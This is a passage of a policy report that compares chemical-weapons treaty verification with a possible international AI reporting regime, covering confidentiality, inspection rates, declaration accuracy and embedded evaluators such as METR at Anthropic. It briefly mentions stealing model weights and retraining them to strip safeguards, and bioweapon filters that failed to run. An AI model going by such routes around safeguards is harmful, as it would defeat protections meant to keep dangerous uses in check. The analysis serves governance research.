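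If nobody objects and each stage runs its full length, a change takes about a year (90 + 90 + 180 days). The Novichok change took longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018. Six weeks later Russia, which Britain blamed for the Salisbury attack but which denied responsibility, submitted its own five-part proposal. The Council backed the three countries' proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February.

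In April 2019 Russia objected to the joint proposal, calling it "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view", according to the Arms Control Association. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's own proposal, so both proposals went to the Conference in November. By then Russia had dropped the most disputed group of chemicals from its list, which the Technical Secretariat thought did not belong in Schedule 1. The Conference adopted both by consensus on 27 November.

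The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), governments had until 2 October 2020, almost 31 months after the poisoning in Salisbury, to declare existing facilities that worked on the new chemicals and planned to continue in 2021. A government that had already dismantled such a facility did not have to declare it. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated.

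The updated list was soon out of date. The nerve agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 appeared on none of the schedules. Kelle reports that its structure combined features of several chemicals that States Parties had added two months earlier. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that another Novichok family was still missing, and that one new entry covered a single chemical but none of its close relatives.

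These gaps limited what states had to declare, and so what the OPCW could expect to hear about before an attack. The poisonings were all still illegal, because the ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

### How fast an AI list would have to change

The Novichok change took nearly 20 months from the first proposal to its entry into force. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a threshold would be about six times too high after that long. If it fell 60-fold a year, the threshold would be more than 800 times too high. Even an undisputed change takes about a year, by which time the threshold would be three to 60 times too high.

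The AI threshold would therefore need revising at least once a year, and perhaps every few months if the higher estimates are right. Governments could agree in advance on a formula that lowers the threshold automatically unless they vote to stop it. Or they could let a technical panel make changes that take effect at once, and hear objections afterwards. Either method would let a change proceed despite an objection, whereas one objection holds up a change under the chemical treaty. States would give up some control over their future obligations, which they might accept more readily for a reporting threshold than for a ban.

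States could also rely less on the list. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* covers plants because of what they could make, so a new nerve agent does not make it outdated. The AI equivalent would be a register of every data centre above a certain capacity, whatever its owner used it for.

Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals often set the threshold for such a site at 10^20 operations per second, the combined maximum speed of the 100,000 invented chips. The chemical rules set a lower threshold for plants that handle phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. An AI register could do the same for sites with very fast connections between their chips, which make them suitable for large training runs, though the parallel is this reference's own.

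Such a register would need fewer revisions than a list of dangerous models or a limit on training compute, but it would still need some, because a data centre of a fixed size can train a more capable model each year, while a chemical plant that makes 200 tonnes a year is about as dangerous now as it was in 1997. The register would also miss models trained across many small sites, and small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. For the sites it did cover, other governments would learn where the chips were but not what the company was doing with them.

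## Whether company secrets would survive

To learn what an AI company does with its chips, other governments would have to ask about its training methods, plans and test results, which competitors would also like to know. Chemical companies similarly worried that inspectors would expose their trade secrets, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on protecting confidential information.

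Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, define confidential business information as anything that gives its holder a commercial advantage because competitors and the public don't widely know it. Formulas, production methods, price codes and customer lists can qualify. They explain that a small process refinement can give a chemical company a significant edge, and that some specialised firms depend on a few such secrets. An inspector checking a declaration of 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol might see a formula or production method that the declaration itself doesn't contain.

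### What the OPCW may collect and who may see it

The OPCW annex first limits the organisation to requiring "the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work. The organisation must also specify as precisely as possible what states have to provide. Inspectors may request only what their mandate requires. If they notice something unrelated to the treaty, such as a new product on a laboratory bench, they must not record it.

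Information is confidential if the government that supplied it says so. The Director-General can also treat it as confidential if its release could damage that state or the working of the treaty. A company has no formal say, so it has to persuade its own government. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) noted that a draft of the annex did not mention proposals from the companies that inspectors would visit, and suggested that states take companies' views into account where necessary. The final annex does not require this, although the OPCW confidentiality policy counts harm to a commercial firm as a reason for secrecy.

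The policy has three levels of classification, based on how much damage a leak could do to the treaty, a state, a company or a citizen.

| Level | Damage from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports; facility agreements; unpublished details of production processes |
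| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their results; process diagrams; lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

A government can classify its yearly declaration at any of these levels. The level determines how carefully people must handle the information, but the government must still show that it is complying, and the policy forbids governments from using secrecy to conceal a violation.

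According to guidance from the OPCW (2008), the organisation needs a state's consent before it publishes anything that state has supplied, even if the information is unclassified. It has since introduced a label for unclassified material, "OPCW OFFICIAL" (Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*).

States have used these rules to protect more than trade secrets. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counts eight countries that have declared chemical weapons but names only seven. The eighth asked the organisation to treat its name as highly protected, so the report calls it "a State Party".

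Technical Secretariat employees can see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and each job description states how much access the job requires. A government must receive at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory. Staff must also store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it concerns, as far as verification allows.

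The most sensitive papers, such as process diagrams, site plans and customer lists, can stay locked up at the plant, where inspectors can consult them during their visit. Somebody who broke into the OPCW's computers would then not find them. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. For the thiodiglycol plant, inspectors could report that the sales records accounted for all 12 tonnes without naming the buyers or giving the prices.

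Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for their employment and five years afterwards. The annex separately forbids former staff to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, and it sets no end date for that duty.

### Tests that report only treaty chemicals

A company can't black out part of a chemical sample the way it can with a document. The instruments that identify a sample's contents could also reveal catalysts, impurities and leftover ingredients, which might help a competitor work out how the company makes its product.

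OPCW inspectors can learn that a sample contains no sarin without learning what else is in it. They use software called AMDIS, which compares readings from the sample with a database of chemicals relevant to the treaty. In its "blinded" mode, the software shows them only the matches.

The software cannot report a chemical that nobody has added to the database, so a new nerve agent might pass unnoticed along with the company's legitimate secrets.

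The United States added its own restriction. When the Senate consented to ratification in April 1997, it required the President to certify that no sample collected in the country would be sent to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 wrote the ban into law. If a test at an American plant gives an unclear result, any further analysis must be done in the United States. This protects the company's secrets, but another government that doubts the result cannot ask for the sample to be analyzed in a country it trusts more.

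### What a company can do after a leak

If an inspector copied the thiodiglycol producer's customer list and sold it to a competitor, the producer could not recover its losses from the OPCW. Under the annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches of confidentiality by its staff.

The producer would have to take its complaint to its own government. If the government made a formal allegation, the Director-General would have to investigate. The Director-General must also investigate without a complaint if there is enough evidence of a violation. Investigators can consult representatives of the company, but its government nominates those representatives.

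If the inspector was responsible, the Director-General would have to take disciplinary action. The penalties for a former inspector are a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial benefits. In a serious case that caused damage, the Director-General could also waive the inspector's immunity so that a national court could hear the case.

These penalties would not compensate the producer. The OPCW policy leaves compensation to national law or to separate agreements between the organisation and its members. The American Implementation Act lets companies sue the United States government over certain losses that OPCW inspectors cause. A company in a country without a similar law might have nobody to sue.

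A government dissatisfied with the Director-General's investigation can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission, but companies cannot bring cases themselves. The commission has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it reports on the facts and makes non-binding recommendations on what to do next. Two states in a dispute with each other can agree beforehand to accept a binding decision.

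According to the OPCW (2016), nobody had asked the commission to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997. Its members still meet every year and practise on invented cases. Melono told the 2024 meeting that staff from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which acts as the commission's registry, would help with that year's exercise. The lack of cases by 2016 could mean that serious leaks were rare, or that companies that suspected a leak had trouble proving it or decided that a non-binding recommendation was not worth the effort.

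### Leaks and espionage

Before the treaty was complete, several governments tested its inspections at sites in their own countries. Greco cites several accounts of these trials that say secrecy problems were solved faster when the inspectors, the government and the site's staff cooperated. Britain ran four trials at military sites using random selective access, in which inspectors choose where to look. It concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning a country's secrets, even at sites where it stored nuclear weapons.

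The British result is encouraging because nuclear weapons stores are among a country's most secret places. But the secrets there were military, and the inspectors were looking for chemical weapons, which are physical objects unlike anything else they were likely to find. A site could hide a warhead's details and still show that it was not a chemical shell. These trials also could not test whether a hostile government would later steal the inspectors' records.

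The OPCW has since found serious breaches by two of its former inspectors. The breaches concerned an investigation into an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, and did not involve company data. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how one inspector, whom it calls Inspector A, disagreed with the official inquiry's handling of two gas cylinders and decided to complete his own study. Against instructions, he recruited university professors to help and gave them a USB drive. He told them it held only public material, but it contained files the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected.

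A version of his study appeared on a website in May 2019. The second inspector had left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing confidential details with former colleagues, some of whom had no need to know them. He also wrote to the Director-General to challenge the official findings. Both men refused to cooperate with the investigators, who interviewed 29 other people but could not find out who had given the study to the website.

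This is the OPCW's account of two people who had publicly or privately disputed its work, so it is not neutral. But it describes a weakness in protecting secrets that any inspectorate would share. Inspector A copied the files even though he had signed a secrecy agreement and knew the rules, and the OPCW opened its investigation only after the study was online.

Governments make mistakes with confidential information too. The OPCW recorded 25 handling errors by States Parties in 2023 and 10 in 2024, and attributes the drop to training. It does not say how many of these errors exposed information to outsiders.

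Foreign intelligence services are a more serious threat. On 10 April 2018, five weeks after the Salisbury poisoning, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, they hired a car and parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW, with its boot facing the building. The boot contained equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wifi network and intercepting its users' login details, with the antenna hidden under a jacket.

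Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April, while the equipment was running, and escorted the four men out of the country. The men had train tickets to Switzerland for the following week, and someone had used one of their laptops to look up a Swiss laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to protect its outside laboratories and contractors as well as its headquarters.

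The OPCW needed outside help to stop this attack. The Dutch spotted the officers during their regular counter-intelligence work, partly thanks to information from another country's service. The OPCW said at the time that cyberattacks on it had increased since early 2018 (UN News, *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack*).

In December 2021, a violent group forced its way into the OPCW's headquarters and slightly injured a guard. The group got into the secure area, but the OPCW (2023) said that confidential information from States Parties "remained protected". The organisation is still improving the building's security, and the Director-General expected construction of new gates and fences to begin at the end of 2026.

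Cyberattacks have continued. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (March 2026) reports that the organisation had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the Council's previous session in October. Many of these may have been ordinary spam or fraud. The Director-General also described an advanced malware campaign that staff had detected and blocked. He warned that a successful campaign of that kind could take full control of the OPCW's information systems or gain access to confidential information.

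None of these accounts describes the theft of a chemical company's trade secrets. That is a reasonably good sign after nearly three decades of inspections, but a skilled spy would try to leave no trace, and a company that lost business to a competitor might never learn why. The record may also be partly due to the OPCW holding few company secrets worth stealing. A foreign intelligence service would gain much more from the OPCW's investigations of chemical attacks than from the tonnage of an ingredient in pen ink.

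### Why AI secrets are easier to copy

The following comparison with AI is this report's own. A competitor who saw the settings on a chemical reactor would learn something useful, but would still have to build a plant, buy the ingredients and train the workers. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so a competitor with a perfect copy would have a model that works as well as the original without having to rebuild it.

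A model with a trillion weights, each taking up two bytes, would be a two-terabyte file, small enough for a portable drive. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the company used to train it. The thief could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Training methods can be even easier to take away, since an inspector might remember the main idea after a single meeting. A competitor who used it could match the hypothetical training run with much less computing. The chemical industry has similar secrets, but a better recipe for a solvent does not usually bring a foreign government closer to a technology it considers vital to its security.

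Most of the hypothetical declaration could be completed without these secrets. The table sorts the information an inspectorate might want by how much a leak would help a competitor.

| Information | What a competitor would gain | Where it could stay |
|---|---|---|
| Address and number of chips | Little, since some of it is visible from outside | International body |
| Dates of training and utilisation | A sense of when the next model is due and how good the company's engineers are | International body, under strict limits |
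| Results of safety tests | The model's strengths and weaknesses, perhaps before its release | Mostly at the company |
| Training code, data and methods | A cheaper way to train a similar model | At the company |
| Weights | The model itself | At the company, where inspectors cannot copy them |

The OPCW's practice of leaving sensitive papers at the plant would suit the information in the last three rows, since an inspectorate that never held model weights could not lose them. It could still lose the information in the first two rows. Passing that information through governments would also create more places to steal it from, because the company, its government and the international body would each hold a copy, and other governments might receive some of it.

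Inspectors would be a bigger risk to company secrets than they are in chemistry. Some senior engineers at AI companies earn many times an OPCW inspector's salary, and a developer could learn a competitor's methods just by hiring a former inspector. A secrecy agreement would forbid the inspector to reveal those methods, but it would be hard to prove that the inspector had used them in the new job. States could bar inspectors from working for a developer for some time after they leave, but would then have to pay them enough to accept that.

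After five years, competitors would probably have little use for a company's secret methods. If efficiency improved threefold a year, new methods would by then be about 240 times as efficient (3^5 = 243). Governments could therefore release some details after a year or two. But a government worried about a model that exists now would not be much reassured by learning about it two years later.

### Embedded assessors and what companies redact

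Some AI companies have started to share information they would not publish with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who get staff-like access under agreed terms. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

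OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, is an early test of how much such an arrangement can reveal. It covers the effect of AI on AI research, one of the hardest items to declare. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

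Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Other governments could therefore read METR's conclusion but could not check the redacted evidence behind it.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. Data that proved how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research might also show competitors which methods worked, and a foreign government that received the data could pass it to its own companies. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping the evidence secret, and readers who can't see it can't judge whether the redactions removed more than necessary.

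METR was able to criticise the company despite the redactions. In a separate review that month, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Even with much of the evidence missing, a foreign government would learn more from an assessor who can publish such a finding than from the company's own account.

Covering a control panel at a chemical plant matters little because inspectors have other evidence. Anthropic's case was harder because the sensitive material was also the most informative. When chemical inspectors report an "uncertainty", the Director-General must take it up with the government concerned. METR disclosed how important the missing evidence was, but its arrangement with Anthropic is voluntary and no international body has to follow up.

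An AI agreement could borrow that part of the chemical procedure. If a company withheld evidence that an assessor considered essential, the assessor would have to say so, and a few cleared officials from the international body could read it at the company without taking copies. The company might refuse to admit officials from a rival country. It might accept neutral experts more readily, but the rival government would then have to trust their judgement.

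### Checks that reveal an answer without the data

Technical checks might reduce the need for anyone to see the secrets. The simplest check would work much like the OPCW's blinded software. A company would load its computing records onto a machine with no outside connection, in a locked room at its own site. A program approved by both sides would add up the chip-days and report only whether the total exceeded a limit. The company would then erase the records from the machine.

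This needs little new science, but both sides have to trust the machine. The company may fear that the inspectors have hidden a transmitter in it, while the inspectors may fear that the company has tampered with the program or loaded false records.

Cryptography can help inspectors detect altered records. Every day during training, the company could run that day's records through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. It would give the inspectors the code and keep the file. If the inspectors later asked to check one day's records at the site, they could calculate the code again and compare the two. Even a small change to the file would produce a different code, so they could tell if the company had rewritten the records after learning which day they had chosen. Hash functions are widely used and take little computing power. However, the code cannot show whether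 the records were true in the first place.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers that went into it. In principle, a company could prove that a model had scored below some limit on a dangerous-capability test while keeping the model's weights secret. Inspectors would still need separate evidence that the tested model was the one the company used.

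These proofs have required far too much computing to be practical for the largest training runs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports taking about 15 minutes to prove one step of training for a model with 10 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would be 100,000 times larger, and its training would take many steps. Checking a finished model's answers is easier. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Newer methods may be faster, but proving an entire frontier training run would require an enormous improvement.

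Some chips offer a quicker alternative called confidential computing. They isolate a calculation so that the machine's owner should be unable to read or change it, then sign a statement of which program ran. Cloud companies already sell this service, and Nvidia's recent AI chips support it. But someone with physical access to the machine may be able to break the protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described an attack, TEE.fail, that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected server processors. With those keys they could forge the signed statements, including ones used to verify Nvidia's chips. An AI company has constant physical access to its own data centre, so inspectors would also need seals, cameras or regular visits.

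Baker and colleagues describe repeating parts of a training run. This could also be done at the company's site, so that the code and data never leave it. As with the locked room, both sides would have to trust the computers, and the method still needs research.

Even a device that worked perfectly could leak secrets through its answers. Suppose inspectors may ask whether a company's training compute is above a figure they choose. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so ten answers that each seem harmless could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

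An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them. That would protect companies, but it would also give AI inspectors the same blind spot as the OPCW's software. If inspectors later realised they should have asked about a different capability, they would need the governments' agreement to add the question.

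## How accurate the chemical declarations have been

A system that keeps company secrets safe is of little use to other governments if the figures it passes on are wrong. Every year the OPCW reports how many sites governments have declared, what its inspectors found at them, how many declarations arrived late, and how often two countries' trade figures agreed. It does not publish individual declarations.

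### How often a plant can expect a visit

At the end of 2024, 80 States Parties had declared 5,502 industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were open to routine inspection, according to the OPCW's report on that year. Inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. The OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that they had carried out another 200 in 2025, across 39 countries.

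| Category | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 | Average gap between visits at the 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 | 37 years |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 | 32 years |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 200 | 25 years |

In 2024, inspectors visited 42 of the 229 Schedule 2 sites, or about 18 per cent. They visited 137 of the 4,441 inspectable OCPFs, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, if every OCPF were equally likely to be selected, each would be inspected once every 32 years on average and would have a 27 per cent chance of inspection in any ten-year period. In practice, the OPCW makes some plants more likely to be selected than others and limits visits to each country, so the average interval is shorter for some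 plants and longer for others.

A Schedule 2 company that misreports its output can therefore expect inspectors within a few years, while an OCPF could submit the same wrong figure for decades without being inspected.

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The number recovered to 160 in 2022 and 196 in 2023. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, an increase the UK government welcomed in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. With the same mix of sites as in 2024, 241 inspections would cover about 165 OCPFs and cut the average wait to 27 years.

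The OPCW may miss even the target for 2026. In March the Director-General warned that the full plan might not be feasible if worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries continued. By then inspectors had completed 45 of the 210 planned visits, which was roughly on schedule.

### What the inspectors found

None of the 200 inspections in 2024 ended in an "uncertainty", the term for a failure to establish something essential. Eleven ended with issues requiring further attention, such as a badly wrong production figure. In 108 inspections, the inspectors recommended that the government supply more information in its declarations. Mistakes in declarations led to three OCPF inspections at sites that were not inspectable.

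The absence of uncertainties is the best result in the OPCW's record. At all 200 sites, inspectors got enough access and information to answer their main questions. But this is weaker evidence about the thousands of sites they didn't visit. Suppose the OPCW had picked the 137 OCPFs at random, and its inspectors never overlooked a serious problem. If 2.2 per cent of all OCPFs had such a problem, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 137 visits (0.978^137 ≈ 0.05). A year in which inspectors find no serious problems is therefore just about compatible with such problems at nearly 100 of the 4,441 sites. Several years in a row with the same result would lower that number.

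Inspectors can also overlook things, especially at an OCPF, where they have only 24 hours. In 2024, OCPF inspections took an average of 8.3 inspector-days (one inspector working for one day), compared with 18 for Schedule 2 inspections.

Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 inspections, down from 11 in each of 2015 and 2016 but up from none in 2021 and 2022. In the other 194, they relied on what they could see, the company's records and its staff's answers. Even if all six were at Schedule 2 sites, where the treaty gives sampling the most weight, a site of that type would be sampled only about once every 38 years on average.

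The 108 recommendations show that more than half of the inspections found something a government could have declared more fully. The OPCW does not break the recommendations down, so they could range from a missing product code to something that matters for verification. The 11 more serious cases make up 5.5 per cent of the inspections. Governments have to correct those errors, but similar errors at other sites will remain until somebody visits or the company notices them.

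The three wasted trips probably took up about 25 inspector-days that the OPCW could have used elsewhere. They did no harm to the ban, because the governments had declared too much. A government that wrongly declared a plant to be below the inspection threshold, or left it out, would keep inspectors away from it. Routine inspectors choose plants from the list that governments give them, so they are much more likely to discover that a government has declared too much than too little.

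### Late and missing declarations

Governments had to declare their industry's 2023 activities by 30 March 2024. The deadline was 31 March in each of the next two years. The table draws on the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025) and *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Governments with no relevant activities do not have to file a declaration, but some file one voluntarily.

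| Deadline | On time, with activities to declare | On time, with nothing to declare | Late, with activities to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 68 | 8 | 20 |
| March 2025 | 69 | 7 | 21 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 6 | Not known at the deadline |

About 77 per cent of the governments with something to declare met the deadline in both 2024 and 2025. China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, which all have large chemical industries, were on time in all three years.

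Some of the others missed the deadline only narrowly. Belgium, for example, filed one day late in 2025. Kuwait, however, filed its declaration covering 2024 almost a year late, on 30 March 2026. Governments are more punctual with their forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 sites. Of the 39 that had such sites to declare for 2025, 37 filed on time.

Punctuality has improved since the treaty's early years. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counts 48 late declarations for 2003 and eight for 2018, the best year on record. However, the OPCW counts a whole declaration as punctual if the government submits its data on one category of chemical by the deadline, even if the rest arrives later.

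Missing declarations are a bigger problem than late ones. In 2024 the Technical Secretariat contacted eight governments that had declared activities for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023, to ask whether those activities were still declarable. Without a declaration, the Secretariat could not tell whether a plant had closed or cut its output, or an official had forgotten to file.

These figures are evidence of how well governments run their reporting systems, but not of whether the declarations are true, because a false declaration submitted by the deadline still counts as on time.

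### When exporters and importers disagree

The OPCW can test declarations without visiting a plant by comparing the exports one government reports with the imports the other reports. If the exporter reports 50 tonnes and the importer reports 20, either one of the figures is wrong or 30 tonnes went somewhere else.

The accuracy of the declarations has been poor. The declarations for 2023 listed 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between States Parties, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The two governments' figures did not match for 567 of these, or 70 per cent. The mismatches involved 89 countries.

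The OPCW does not give the causes, but its reporting rules leave room for several innocent ones. Take the 2.5 tonnes of thiodiglycol that the plant in the earlier example exported in 2025:

- If the shipment left in late December and arrived in January, the exporter would declare it for 2025 and the importer for 2026.
- If the chemical travelled as a 50 per cent solution, the shipment would weigh 5 tonnes. An importing official who copied the weight from a customs form would declare twice the correct amount.
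- If the goods passed through a port in a third country, the exporter might name that country as the destination while the final buyer's government named the exporter as the source. One shipment would then leave two entries without a match.
- If the importer bought a finished product and did not know that it contained thiodiglycol, its government might declare nothing.

For 2023, declarations showed 124 States Parties buying or selling Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 88 declared any activities of their own. At least 36 countries therefore appear in the trade figures only because a trading partner declared the trade. Many of them may have imported less than the 30 tonnes that would have required a declaration.

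Innocent mismatches make it hard to notice one caused by diversion to a weapons program. Even if diversion always produced a mismatch, about 70 per cent of ordinary transfers produce one too, so a mismatch would make diversion only about 1.4 times as likely as it seemed before (1 ÷ 0.70). The Secretariat would have to work through hundreds of clerical problems to find the one diversion. It asks the governments concerned to explain mismatches, but the number of mismatches suggests that this has not fixed the causes.

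Trade in Schedule 1 chemicals shows that the method can work. Governments declared 29 such transfers for 2023. Both sides reported 28 of them, and only the receiving government reported the other. If declarations of ordinary Schedule 2 and 3 transfers disagreed this rarely, a mismatch would make diversion 29 times as likely and would be well worth investigating.

Schedule 1 transfers are easier to track because there are few of them and governments notify the OPCW of each one as well as declaring it at the end of the year. Schedule 3 trade came to about 569,000 tonnes in 2023, and the annual declaration combines all shipments to each country into a single total.

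An AI agreement could copy the Schedule 1 method for advanced chips, which come in countable units with serial numbers. Both governments would report each large shipment, with its serial numbers, when it left and when it arrived. They would also need one rule for shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next, and another for goods that pass through a third country. The check would still fail for trade with a country outside the agreement. In 2023, seven States Parties exported Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members, and the OPCW had no importer's declaration to compare with theirs.

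### Visiting every large data centre

Inspectors under an AI agreement could avoid the long gaps between OCPF visits if they had far fewer sites to check. The OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days. By this report's own calculation, the same effort spread across an illustrative 50 large data centres would allow about 44 inspector-days a year at each. A team of four could then spend 11 days a year at every site, whereas OCPF inspections last 24 hours and reach one site in 32 each year.

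Annual visits would greatly limit how long a false declaration could last. A company that declared 100,000 chips but had 150,000 would have to hide the other 50,000 from inspectors within 12 months. Governments would also no longer have to judge thousands of unvisited sites from a small sample.

This advantage depends on where governments set the threshold. Under the MIRI draft treaty, any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. If this rule covered 5,000 sites and inspectors still made 200 visits a year, each site would be inspected once every 25 years on average, the same as in the chemical system. Governments could inspect the largest sites every year and choose among the rest at random, much as the OPCW treats Schedule 2 sites differently from OCPFs.

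With yearly visits, the 90-day training run in the earlier example could also begin and end between two inspections, so inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips had done between visits. Inspectors also could not learn from visiting a building how capable a model was or how much AI was speeding up a company's research, so they would start with the company's own account of both.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

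METR has tested one such account. Anthropic's 14 August 2026 report on the risks from its models covered the period up to 15 July. In it, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses it to set a threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

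*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a less definite private version that METR could also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought a public figure of about two would have been more informative than a statement that the speed-up was below two.

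METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, read its findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

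The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which matters most near a threshold. A chemical company can weigh 0.98 tonnes of product and show that it is below a 1-tonne threshold, but nobody can measure research speed that finely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. An indicator of 1.97 is therefore too close to two for anyone to say which side of the line the company is on.

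An AI declaration could address this by requiring a central figure, a range and the method behind the range. If the range included the threshold, the company would have to treat the threshold as possibly crossed. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to report the doubts in its private version along with "not yet".

METR (2026) had already warned Anthropic about this subject in May 2026, when it found that the equivalent section of the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and prepared an updated review to accompany it. The OPCW also asks governments to correct and resubmit faulty declarations, but two critical reviews in a row suggest that correcting one report does not ensure that the next will be better.

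The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic checking the claim. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their work totalled roughly 140 working days, nearly eight times the average for a Schedule 2 chemical inspection. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

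A lighter review would probably have missed some of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers working only from a company's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its figures, but they cannot check the figures against the company's data.

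In the August report, Anthropic also admitted an embarrassing failure that an outsider would have struggled to uncover. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. If Anthropic did not notice the failure at the time, it could have declared during those 11 months that the filters were working, and been wrong without intending to deceive anyone.

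All this evidence comes from one company, which chose to give METR access, so it is a poor guide to how accurately other developers report. It does show why it matters which version of a report a government sees. A foreign government that read only the public version in August would have read that Anthropic's research had not yet doubled in speed, while Anthropic thought it plausibly had.

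## Whether rivals can believe a government that reports on its own companies

When a company reports through its home government, a foreign government has to trust both. The home government compiles the declaration, escorts the inspectors and answers their questions. If a rival thinks the home government would lie, even accurate figures may not reassure it.

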